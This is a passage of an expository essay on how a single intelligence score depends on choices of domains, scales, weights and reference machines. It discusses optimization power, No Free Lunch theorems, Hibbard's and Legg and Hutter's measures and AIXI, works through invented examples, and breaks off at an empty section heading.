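# Dividing and weighting domains in a single score of intelligence

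## What a single intelligence score adds together

An intelligence score is one number that stands for how well a mind does at many different things. IQ tests produce such numbers for people, and AI researchers have tried to define one that would fit animals and machines as well. When two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, surveyed the existing definitions of intelligence in 2007, they found them converging on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", according to MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013). (An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California.)

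If intelligence covers a wide range of areas, a mind that is strong in one area and weak in another has no overall level until somebody decides which areas to count, how to measure success in each, how much each matters and how to combine the results. Two people can make these decisions sensibly and still disagree about which of two minds is more intelligent.

People have decent reasons for wanting a single score. It would let them compare very different minds. MIRI quotes Albus, who in 1991 asked for a definition of intelligence that covers everything from an insect to an Einstein and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build. A single score would also show progress. Developers of self-driving cars had exact figures, such as accident rates and the share of the time a car drove unassisted, but they could see each figure improve without knowing how much it would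 matter in the end. MIRI thinks AI research as a whole is in the same position. Forecasts and laws about machines "above human level" also seem to need a defined human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, argued by analogy in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that an engineer who knows only that some things fly and others don't must put a number on lift to work out how close a given machine is to flying.

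### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky's own proposal, from the autumn of 2008, is that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". The phrase closes his post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), and the measure behind it goes back six weeks further, to Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*. Optimization in his sense means steering the world toward outcomes that the mind prefers. To measure it, take every outcome that could have come about and rank them all by the mind's preferences. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the mind reached, and divide by the number of all outcomes. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target the mind hit. A logarithm turns the fraction into bits:

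optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which a mind gets the second best of eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good as the one it got (the best outcome and that outcome itself), so it scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so at 20 bits that fraction is about one in a million.

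The word "efficient" adds one more step, which is to divide the optimization power by the resources the mind used.

Counting outcomes works only when they come in separate units. Otherwise, somebody has to choose how to measure how much of the space of possibilities each outcome takes up, and a commenter under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* asked Yudkowsky how he would choose. He had already conceded in *Optimization* that exact measurement is possible only in small, formal domains. The measure also depends on knowing what the mind wants. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this with pizza in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If Alice likes pepperoni and hates pineapple, ending up with a pineapple pizza suggests that she steered badly, but the same pizza would be a success for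 Bob, who has the opposite tastes.

Bits also measure how rare a success is, which can differ from how hard it is to achieve. Another commenter on the *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* post, Toby, compared two tasks. In the first, a program has to print ten million identical binary digits. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code will do it. In the second, the ten million digits have to play as a nice-sounding song. Far more strings qualify, so success earns fewer bits, though almost anyone would call it the harder task. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because a person sees the short program at once. A searcher who could only try random strings and be told whether each one qualified would find it the harder of the two. That's a fair defence of bits as a measure of rarity, but it is less help for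 adding bits across domains, because a mind's ten million bits for printing the same digit repeatedly would far exceed whatever it had earned at chess.

### From several domains to one number

Nothing so far settles how to treat two domains together. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky wrote that he does not directly equate intelligence with raw optimization power "in an arbitrary domain". One reader there complained that the domain was getting very little attention, and in the later thread Toby asked for a worked example over a set of domains.

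The fullest later statement is in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where improved intelligence means hitting a narrower target, with less computation, by strategies that work across a wider range of domains. A mind that improves in all three respects has clearly become more intelligent. But the definition does not rank a mind that hits very narrow targets in three domains against one that hits middling targets in thirty, because Yudkowsky does not specify how much breadth makes up for a given loss of precision. Twelve years later, in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement to their book, he and Soares describe a more general intelligence as one that can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but say they have no way of quantifying challenges and environments that would make this a formal definition.

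Some writers choose a weighting without quite noticing. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence*, a reference page on the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's posts, compares the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him. It counts Kasparov as the more intelligent because, although Deep Blue was the better optimizer at chess, he would have won in almost any other relevant domain. This in effect counts the domains each one wins and gives every domain equal weight. The method gives the right answer about Kasparov, but it depends heavily on what "relevant" means, since someone could list a thousand variants of chess and call each one a domain.

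Treating all the domains as one large problem still requires weighting them, because the measure needs a single preference ordering over the combined outcomes. Somebody has to decide whether a brilliant proof with a clumsy walk ranks above a decent proof with a decent walk, and that decision sets how much proving counts relative to walking. Bits from independent domains can be added without such a decision. If a random pick equals or beats a mind's result one time in 64 in one domain and one time in 8 in another, it does so in both one time in 512, which is 9 bits, or 6 plus 3. But this sum counts only outcomes that are at least as good in both domains, so it leaves out every outcome in which a gain in one domain makes up for a loss in the other.

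It is better to have the exchange rates in the open. Written out in general, a composite score over *n* domains is

score = R( w₁·s₁(x₁), w₂·s₂(x₂), …, wₙ·sₙ(xₙ) )

where x₁ is the raw result in the first domain, s₁ converts that result to a common scale, w₁ is the weight of the domain, and R is the rule that combines everything into one number.

Whoever builds the score therefore makes four choices. The first is which domains to include and where to draw the boundaries between them. The second is the scale, such as bits, percentages of correct answers or ranks among other minds. The third is the weights, which set how much a unit of success in one domain counts against a unit in another. A score taken over every possible problem can distinguish between minds only if some problems count for more than others. The fourth is the rule for combining the results. Builders usually add them, but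 they could also multiply them or take only the worst one.

People outside AI have used this form for decades. Economists and statisticians call the result a composite indicator, and governments use such indicators to rank countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* gives technical guidelines for building them in fields such as industrial competitiveness and sustainable development. When Saisana and Tarantola (2002) reviewed existing indicators for the European Commission, they recorded the number and type of each one's sub-indicators, the preliminary treatment of the data (such as normalisation) and the weighting system. These correspond to the list, the scale and the weights. Their review also describes an indicator in general as a "mathematical combination" of its parts, which corresponds to the rule. Unlike a score of intelligence, a ranking of countries usually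 has an official purpose that helps to settle what counts.

MIRI came close to stating a purpose. In a footnote to *What is Intelligence?*, it concedes that "optimization power divided by resources used" is still vague. To make it more precise, MIRI suggests a standard set of preferences and a standard set of environments, both weighted toward human concerns. Science would count for more than abstract art, and success inside the solar system for more than success inside a black hole. Few people would object to either example, but the footnote gives no numbers for harder comparisons, such as science against persuasion or housework.

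### Three invented minds

An example with invented minds and scores shows the consequences. Each mind has a score in bits in three domains (calculation, language and movement). Each is trying to succeed at the tasks in all three, so a low score does not come from pursuing a different goal.

| Mind | Calculation | Language | Movement | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 3 | 21 |
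| B | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

Mind A's 12 bits in calculation mean that it reached an outcome that only one in 4,096 would match or beat. B's 4 bits in calculation correspond to one in 16. The single score adds the bits from each domain without rescaling them. With equal weights, A comes first, B is one bit behind, and C is much further behind.

A and B both score higher than C in every column. One mind dominates another when it scores at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one, so A and B both dominate C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is ahead in calculation, B is ahead in movement, and they tie in language.

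Now let the weights vary. Write *c*, *l* and *m* for the weights of calculation, language and movement, all of them positive. The totals are

A = 12c + 6l + 3m

B = 4c + 6l + 10m

C = 3c + 5l + 2m

Subtracting B's score from A's leaves 8c − 7m, where c is the weight of calculation and m is the weight of movement. Language drops out because the two minds tie there. So A ranks above B exactly when c is greater than 7/8 of m. Equal weights barely meet this condition. If calculation and language keep a weight of 1 and movement goes up to 1.2, A scores 21.6 and B scores 22. B now ranks higher, though neither mind has changed. This is a ranking reversal, in which two minds swap order because someone changed a domain boundary, a scale, a weight or the combining rule.

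A weight of 1.2 is defensible. Someone who wants a mind to run a warehouse might well set it higher, and someone who wants help with a tax return would set it lower. If both weight domains by their own concerns, as MIRI recommends in its footnote, they will rank A and B in opposite orders without either being mistaken.

C comes last under any positive weights, because A's total exceeds C's by 9c + l + m and B's exceeds it by c + l + 8m. More generally, a weighted sum with positive weights always places a dominated mind below the mind that dominates it, because no term in the difference between their totals is negative and at least one is positive.

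The other three choices can reverse A and B too, with the weights left equal:

- Strike calculation off the list and B wins by 16 to 9.
- Rescale each result as a fraction of the best score in its domain, and B edges ahead by 2.33 to 2.30.
- Judge each mind by its weakest domain instead of its total, and B wins again, by 4 to 3.

C is last every time. An analyst can therefore check for dominance before anybody has argued about weights. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, a British civil service manual for choosing between options on several criteria, has its users draw up the table of results and check it for dominance before they ask the people involved what they care about.

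Dominance still depends on which domains are on the list. If smell is added as a fourth domain, and C has 9 bits there while the others have none, neither A nor B dominates C any longer. If smell also counts one and a half times, C comes first, with 23.5 against 21 and 20. This matters for thresholds because some of the best-known ones are worded in terms of dominance rather than a total. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Yudkowsky quotes, defined an ultraintelligent machine in 1965 as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and MIRI likewise describes superintelligence as surpassing humans "in all capacities". Applying either definition requires no weights, but someone must still decide which domains to include.

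When neither mind dominates the other, one response is to leave the pair unranked. After the economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources made little sense, Yudkowsky agreed in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that the division was "handwaving" and allowed that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of minds but not others. His worry was about resources, but a partial ordering also works for domains. It puts C below both A and B, and the table alone doesn't rank A against B. Some minds can still be compared without a single number. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" but still hold that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees, a gap that looks much more like the one between A and C than the one between A and B. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI systems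 will often differ from humans as A and B differ from each other, being superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and that general intelligence "defies nonarbitrary reduction to a single linear quantity".

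## Choosing the class of problems: the No Free Lunch theorems

Under conditions that look mild, a score that counts every possible problem equally is the same for every mind. Such a score would otherwise be attractive, because its builder wouldn't have to pick domains by hand and nobody could object that it favours calculation over movement. The theorems that prove this result are called the "No Free Lunch" theorems, and the best known is in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997).

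### Every search has the same record

Wolpert and Macready study blind search. A search algorithm picks a point, learns the value at that point, uses what it has learned to pick another, and goes on until it has made *m* probes. A function assigns a value to every point, so each possible function is a separate problem. In the version that Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give, the theorem covers any two searches *a* and *b*, any number of probes, any way of scoring the values found, and any score *k*:

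number of functions on which *a* scores *k* = number of functions on which *b* scores *k*

The theorem has three conditions. There must be finitely many points and finitely many possible values, which is always true on a digital computer. Only probes of new points count, so revisiting a point neither helps nor hurts a search's score. And the count must include every possible function exactly once.

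This is stronger than a statement about averages. If *a* scores 10 on forty functions, so does *b*, and the same is true of every other score, so the two searches have the same average, median and worst result. Two of the builder's four choices therefore don't help here. Rescaling the results won't separate *a* from *b*, because the theorem holds for any way of scoring. Nor will a combining rule that treats all the problems alike, such as taking the worst result.

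No search can dominate another either, because the dominant one would have a higher total and the theorem makes all the totals equal. So an analyst who includes every possible function can't get even a partial ordering of searches.

### Three points and eight functions

The smallest interesting case has three points in a row. A function assigns each point a value of 0 or 1, so there are eight functions: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. The goal of the search is to find a 1.

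Whichever point it probes first, the value there is 1 in four of the eight functions. In the other four it has to try again, and whichever of the two remaining points it picks is a 1 in two of them. So any search that never repeats a probe finds a 1 within two probes in six functions out of eight, or 3/4. Cleverness about the second probe makes no difference, because across all eight functions the value at one point carries no information about the others. (A search that wasted its second probe on the same point would succeed in only 1/2, hence the condition about repeats.)

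If we keep only the four functions that never decrease from left to right (000, 001, 011 and 111), a single probe at the right end finds a 1 in three of them, while a probe at the left end finds one only in 111. If we instead keep only the four that never increase (000, 100, 110 and 111), the counts are reversed.

| Functions included | One probe at the left end | One probe at the right end |
|---|---|---|
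| All eight | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Never decreasing | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Never increasing | 3/4 | 1/4 |

This ranking reversal comes entirely from the choice of problems. Calling the right-end search better requires a view about which functions it will be run on.

### When the tie breaks

All searches also tie on some classes smaller than the full set of eight functions. Igel and Toussaint report a sharper theorem, which Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001: all searches tie on a class of equally weighted functions if and only if the class is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the class among the points gives a function that is also in the class. The class {100, 010, 001} is closed, but the never-decreasing class isn't, because it contains 001 and lacks 100.

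Igel and Toussaint then extend the condition to unequal weights. All searches perform equally well on average if and only if any two functions that take the same values equally often have the same weight. One search can therefore do better on average than another only if the weights depend on where the values lie. In the three-point case, a builder could give 000 ten times the weight of every other function and all searches would still tie, because 100, 010 and 001 would have equal weights, and so would 011, 101 and 110.

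Closed classes are rare. Igel and Toussaint's formula gives 15 closed classes out of 255 for three points and two values, and 31 out of 65,535 for four points, so in all but very small spaces a class drawn at random will almost never produce a tie. This argument is weaker than it looks, since nobody draws their problems at random from all possible classes. Igel and Toussaint's better argument is that real problems usually come with a notion of neighbouring points. If the values at neighbouring points can't differ by the largest possible amount (a slight change to a recipe can't turn the best cake into the worst), then shuffling the values would produce functions outside the class, so the class isn't closed.

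### Learning from examples

A mind that learns from examples has the same difficulty. Suppose a learner has seen a 0 at the left point and a 0 in the middle. Two functions still fit, 000 and 001, so a learner that expects the pattern to continue is right in one case and wrong in the other. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows more generally that with *n* points, *k* possible values and *m* points already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and each possible value at an unseen point occurs in exactly 1/k of them. A learner that starts by treating all functions as equally likely therefore learns nothing about the unseen points, however much data it sees.

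*A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) expresses this as a trade-off in which a learner loses in some situations whatever it gains over guessing in others. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) proves a related law about an algorithm's bias toward a target, defined as its chance of hitting the target minus that of random sampling. Over all targets of a given size, these biases add up to zero. The paper also proves a bound, which implies that for targets taking up a thousandth of the space, no algorithm can beat random sampling by ten percentage points on more than about 1% of them.

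Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes two scientists who choose from the same set of learning methods. The first tests the methods on held-out data and uses whichever did best, which is ordinary cross-validation. The second runs the same test but uses whichever did worst. Averaged over all possible functions, the two scientists perform equally well.

Wolpert agrees that nobody would hire the second scientist. He observes that researchers argue about whether to prefer simple or smooth hypotheses but never about whether to test on fresh data. Contests that rank algorithms on hidden test questions also assume that results on fresh data predict results on other problems, as does any intelligence score meant to predict how a mind will do on problems outside the test.

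### Hibbard's agents

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) extends the result from blind search and learning to agents that act in a world and collect rewards. Its environments are finite-state machines, devices with a fixed number of internal states. At each step, the machine's current state and the agent's action determine the reward, the agent's next observation and the machine's next state. An agent's value in one machine is a weighted sum of its rewards up to a time limit. Its intelligence is a weighted average of its values over all the machines, in which machines with the same number of states count equally.

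Hibbard's Proposition 2 is that every agent then has the same intelligence:

intelligence = sum of the possible rewards ÷ number of possible rewards

If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, a careful planner scores 1/2, and so does an agent that acts at random.

The proof requires what Hibbard calls the no-repeating-state condition, under which a machine never returns to a state it has left. For any state and action, the proof groups the machines that are identical except for the reward they give there. The agent can't tell these machines apart before it reaches that state, and it never returns to it. Across the group, it therefore receives every possible reward equally often, whatever its strategy.

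A toy example shows how much depends on the condition. Suppose a machine has one state and two buttons, and each button either always gives a reward of 0 or always gives a reward of 1. There are four such machines, and the agent gets two presses. An agent that repeats a press if it was rewarded and otherwise switches buttons averages 5/8 per press over the four machines. One that always presses the same button averages 1/2, and one that switches after a reward and otherwise stays averages 3/8. All four machines count equally, but the first agent still scores highest because it uses what it learned from the first press to choose the second. Equal weights produce a tie only when what an agent learns is of no later use.

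Hibbard defends the condition with the second law of thermodynamics. Some irreversible process is always under way somewhere, so the universe as a whole never returns to exactly the same state. That seems right, but people don't need exact repetition. As Hibbard points out, they predict by noticing that a situation resembles earlier ones. His equal weighting makes resemblance useless for prediction, because for every machine that gives similar rewards in similar states, there are many that don't. He concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

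### The reply that the world has structure

The standard objection is that the actual world is nothing like a uniform draw from all possible functions. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) raised it against Schaffer in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* They accepted his law as true but argued that adding up performance while ignoring the probability of each situation makes sense only in a uniformly random universe. If each situation is weighted by its probability, the gains and losses cancel only if the universe has certain symmetries, which there is no prior reason to expect. Wolpert and Macready (1997) accepted the objection's premise, granting that no practitioner faces a uniform distribution of problems.

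I think the objection is correct, but Wolpert answers that knowing the distribution isn't uniform doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. If one averages over all possible distributions instead of all possible functions, the algorithms tie again. Someone who knows only that some three-point functions are more likely than others, but not which ones, has no reason to probe the right end rather than the left.

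A little more knowledge does help. Suppose a searcher knows that the values never change direction, but not whether they rise or fall. Six functions fit, all but 010 and 101. A single probe finds a 1 in half of them, whichever point it tests. With two probes, testing both ends finds a 1 in five of the six, while testing the middle and one end finds a 1 in only four. A fairly vague fact about the world can therefore be enough to rank two strategies, but it has to be about what the structure is.

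### A free lunch for simple worlds

One candidate for such a fact is that the world tends to follow simple patterns. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) assume that an unknown computer program generated the function, and they give each function a weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that produces it (leaving aside, for now, which machine runs the programs). A uniform average puts nearly all its weight on functions with no discernible pattern, because nearly all functions have none. Weighting by simplicity shifts weight toward functions with a pattern, and Everitt and colleagues argue that it does so without favouring any particular kind of pattern.

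They prove that searches then no longer all perform equally, provided the search space is large enough. The proof considers functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a short program produces the function however large the space is. For some other positions, the program has to specify where the 1 is, which takes many more bits in a large space. These functions contain the same values but have different weights, so by Igel and Toussaint's condition some searches do better than others. Everitt and colleagues show that this remains true when performance is measured by the number of probes a search needs to find the maximum.

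Everitt and colleagues use the same functions, which they call needles in a haystack, to derive upper bounds on how much a search can improve on random search. With a million points, specifying a needle takes about 20 bits plus a fixed overhead, compared with about a million bits for a typical patternless function with two values. Because needles are so simple, simplicity weights give them a substantial share of the total weight. But if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, every search needs half a million probes on average. They deduce that under simplicity weights, too, the expected number of probes grows in proportion to the size of the space, so no search can beat random search by more than a constant factor.

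Their second argument covers searches that a computer can run. A short program can take any such search, simulate it on every possible function and output the function on which it does worst. That function is simple because a short program produces it, so its weight doesn't shrink as the space grows.

But the constant in these bounds could be enormous. For a search that takes 100 bits to describe, the second argument shows only that it must probe about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the space, which on a million points is far less than one probe. Everitt and colleagues regard the bound as mainly of theoretical importance. They also note that simplicity weighting works much better for predicting sequences, where methods based on it are optimal in a certain sense. A test that uses such weights may therefore separate good predictors from bad ones more sharply than it separates blind searchers from one another.

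### Results without an average

Everything so far depends on weighting the problems, even if only equally. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves results that require no weighting. In the paper, a learner sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and predicts each digit before it appears. The learner succeeds if, from some point onward, all its predictions are correct.

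Belot shows that any method succeeds on only countably many sequences (few enough to number 1, 2, 3 and so on) and fails on uncountably many. This is because once a method has made its last mistake on a sequence, its predictions determine the rest. Each sequence it succeeds on is therefore determined by a finite opening stretch, and there are only countably many of those.

A more lenient standard allows mistakes to continue as long as their frequency approaches zero. Each method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these sequences still form a meagre set, which in topological terms is negligible next to the set of failures. Belot gets a similar result when both the learner and the sequence must be computable, using a version of meagreness adapted to computation. This matters for the reply about structure because every computable sequence follows some rule.

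Belot also shows that there is no best method. Reversing all of a method's predictions gives an "evil twin" that succeeds on none of the sequences the original succeeds on. Other rivals are better than the original. Belot quotes an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that, for any learning machine, there is a regularity it can't learn and a second machine that can learn this regularity and everything the first can. One such regularity is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the first machine predicts. The second machine predicts that sequence until the data depart from it, then copies the first.

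In this setting, one mind can dominate another, which was impossible over Wolpert and Macready's full set of functions. But the second machine can't be the best possible one, because the same construction also applies to it.

Belot's results are harder to dismiss than the uniform average, but they don't show that a learner should expect to fail. A meagre set can still contain every sequence a learner will ever meet. Going from "most sequences" to "most sequences in practice" requires assigning probabilities to sequences, which reopens the argument about structure.

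### What a builder has to concede

A score meant to distinguish between minds must favor some problems over others. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws this conclusion for machines that are supposed to learn any task, and argues that "general learning" has no meaning until somebody specifies a distribution of tasks. This seems right. The paper adds that once the distribution is fixed, the learner can't claim to be universal, which is true if universality means success on every conceivable function. But most conceivable functions are noise, and being unable to predict coin tosses doesn't count against a person's general intelligence. Legg and Hutter asked for a wide range of environments, and a range can be very wide without including noise. The theorems don't rule out a mind that does well across all of such a range.

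The No Free Lunch theorems also do not imply that every choice of problems is equally good, because they contain no premise about which problems actually occur. To argue that a score favouring predictable worlds is no better than one favouring unpredictable worlds, a critic would have to add the premise that both kinds of world are equally likely, which is the uniform assumption again.

Favouring structured problems is a small assumption for a builder, because almost everyone already favours them, but it leaves most of the weighting undecided. Calculation, language and movement all have plenty of structure, so a preference for structure doesn't determine whether mind A, with its 12 bits in calculation, should rank above mind B, with its 10 in movement.

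## Weighting problems by their simplicity

Preferring structured problems still leaves infinitely many to weight. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed setting all the weights by one rule, under which a problem counts more if a shorter computer program can produce it.

Their problems are environments that return observations and rewards, as in Hibbard's measure, but they needn't be finite and may respond at random, as long as a computer can calculate the probabilities. Write μ for an environment, K(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and V(μ) for the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it, which by definition is never more than 1. Then

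universal intelligence = sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ) over all computable environments μ

These are the simplicity weights that Everitt and colleagues use for search problems, so an environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. In terms of a composite score, the list contains every computable environment, the scale is expected reward, the weights come from program length, and the combining rule is addition.

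Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. If an intelligence test includes the series 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but no examiner would accept that answer. If simple environments count for more, an agent that prefers simple explanations will on average outscore one that doesn't.

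This approach appeals to a builder because nobody has to list domains. The sum already includes any task that someone can write as a program that gives rewards, such as chess, arithmetic or steering a simulated body, and the program's length sets the task's weight. Legg and Hutter contrast this with ordinary intelligence tests, where the mix of logic puzzles and vocabulary depends on the makers' culture and values. They regard computation as a more neutral basis because every general model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things. The No Free Lunch theorems don't apply because the weights aren't uniform.

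The measure also puts some simple agents in a sensible order. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it needs a fairly long program. Deep Blue also fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. The learner takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit some regularity in a great many environments.

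Rewards also have to be weighted over time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time horizon by admitting only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so the balance between early and late rewards is built into each environment.

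### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) gives the example of Lisp, a programming language built around lists, and Prolog, one built around logical rules. On a Lisp-like reference machine, environments made of lists have short programs and therefore large weights, while a Prolog-like machine gives large weights to environments with logical rules. Anyone trying to raise an agent's score would therefore work on different skills depending on the machine.

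A theorem limits how much the choice of universal machine matters. Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for anything by at most a constant, because a universal machine can run any other machine's programs once it has an interpreter, a program that translates between the two. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that probabilities likewise differ between two machines by at most a constant factor, and that theorists have therefore treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant. But the constant can be large. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which uses a language model as its reference machine, notes that the constant is as large as the interpreter.

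Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that changing the machine changes a simplicity-based predictor's total number of errors only by a constant. That is good enough for predicting a sequence, because fifty extra errors hardly matter over a million predictions.

Rankings are different because they depend on the relative weights of environments. Suppose each machine can run the other's programs using an interpreter only ten bits long. Two environments that each need 15 bits on the first machine might need 5 and 25 on the second, which would change their relative weight from 1:1 to about a million to one. For the same reason, the theorem guarantees that two agents keep their order on the second machine only if one scores about a million times as much as the other on the first. The constant's effect doesn't fade as it does in prediction, because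 the environments with the largest weights have the shortest programs, and ten bits is a big change to a short program.

Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can change the relative intelligence of agents.

### Hibbard's one-bit environment

Hibbard's equal weighting of finite machines gives all agents the same score. He also proved that weighting environments by program length can let a single environment almost entirely determine an agent's score. He showed in Proposition 1 that for any environment μ and any ε > 0, there is a universal machine on which every agent's intelligence is at least half its reward in μ and exceeds that half by less than ε.

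The proof changes how an ordinary universal machine reads programs. The one-bit program "1" now runs μ, and every ordinary program needs a fixed number of zeros in front of it. The new machine is still universal because it can run everything the old one could.

On this machine μ has a weight of 1/2. If the prefix is ten zeros long, every other environment needs ten more bits than on the old machine, which divides its weight by 1,024. The weights there can't add up to more than 1, so all the other environments now have a combined weight of less than 1/1,000.

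To see the effect on a ranking, let μ be chess. Suppose that Deep Blue earns 0.9 at chess and 0.1 in every other environment, while the basic learner earns nothing at chess and 0.3 everywhere else. On the ordinary machine, chess needs 1,000 bits, and all the other environments have a combined weight of 0.8. (All these figures are invented.)

| Reference machine | Weight of chess | Weight of everything else | Deep Blue | Basic learner |
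|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | almost 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Hibbard's | 0.5 | 0.0008 | 0.45 | 0.0002 |

The learner's score is three times Deep Blue's on the first machine and less than a thousandth of Deep Blue's on the second. Both scores follow Legg and Hutter's formula, so the formula alone can't exclude the second machine.

### How the optimal agent can come last

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence, though no computer can run it exactly. AIXI starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the environments it might be in, based on their simplicity weights. It updates these probabilities as it observes more, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. If AIXI's prior and the measure use the same machine, AIXI gets the top score by construction. Leike and Hutter studied what happens when the machines differ.

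Their main tool is what they call the dogmatic prior. It can be built around any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), however poor, such as doing nothing. The prior puts half its weight on an environment that behaves as AIXI's usual prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but permanently stops all rewards the first time the agent departs from it. It puts a small weight on the usual mixture of environments. If that small weight is 1/200, the agent assigns odds of 100 to 1 that departing from the policy will end all rewards. It therefore follows the policy whenever it expects to earn more than about 1% of the maximum reward by doing so.

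Experience doesn't correct this belief, because while the agent obeys, the punishing environment produces the same observations as the usual mixture. The agent could test the threat only by disobeying. In Leike and Hutter's example, a policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and earns a reward for each correct bit. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will stick to this policy, although tossing a coin would do better.

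For any version of the measure, some computable policy scores close to the minimum. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate that policy for any number of steps, so AIXI with that prior also scores close to the minimum.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Suppose a measure puts 99% of the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Hibbard described a similar trick in 2008, using an environment that gives AIXI no reward during its first *n* steps and gives a rival agent full reward.

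Conversely, any computable policy can come as close as one likes to the maximum score if the universal prior is chosen to suit it. Even an agent that does nothing can then count as almost maximally intelligent. The maximum is only the best score available under that prior, however, and it may be quite low if most of the weight lies on an environment that punishes any activity.

Dominance needs no weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads them to that situation and then gives one of them full reward forever and the other none. A builder who includes every computable environment therefore can't make even the kind of comparison that put mind C below minds A and B.

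### The search for a natural machine

Hardly anyone would choose Hibbard's machine or a dogmatic prior in good faith. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for instance by capping its number of internal states and symbols. They expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they report that the order of their simple example agents wasn't particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. But they don't prove the first claim, and their example agents are mostly refinements of one another.

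Another proposal is to require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. Leike and Hutter calculate that if the threshold for disobedience is 1%, running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only about seven extra bits. In the other direction, the number of extra bits grows with the length of the policy, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. A limit on interpreter length might therefore have to be very strict to exclude such machines. Somebody would also have to choose the standard machine, so the original problem of choosing a machine would remain.

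Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid choosing a standard computer. He reasoned that an unnatural computer should be hard for other computers to emulate. If computers emulated one another at random, and the process settled down, the long-run share of time spent on each computer would measure how natural it was. He proved that the process has no such stable distribution over the set of all computers, and the reason suggested to him that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of computer would fail too. Restricting the process to some class of computers might reduce the dependence, but someone must then choose the class. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds the condition that a class of natural machines with desirable properties for prediction can't allow arbitrary weights.

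Hibbard suggests, more concretely, writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because people describe the physical world largely in numbers. He would also set upper and lower limits on program length. Legg and Veness likewise say that if the reference machine is to be complex, it should resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. These ideas are sensible, but they give up neutrality. Someone who builds space and physics into the machine has chosen to make movement count for more, much as if they had raised its weight directly.

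### Legg and Veness's test

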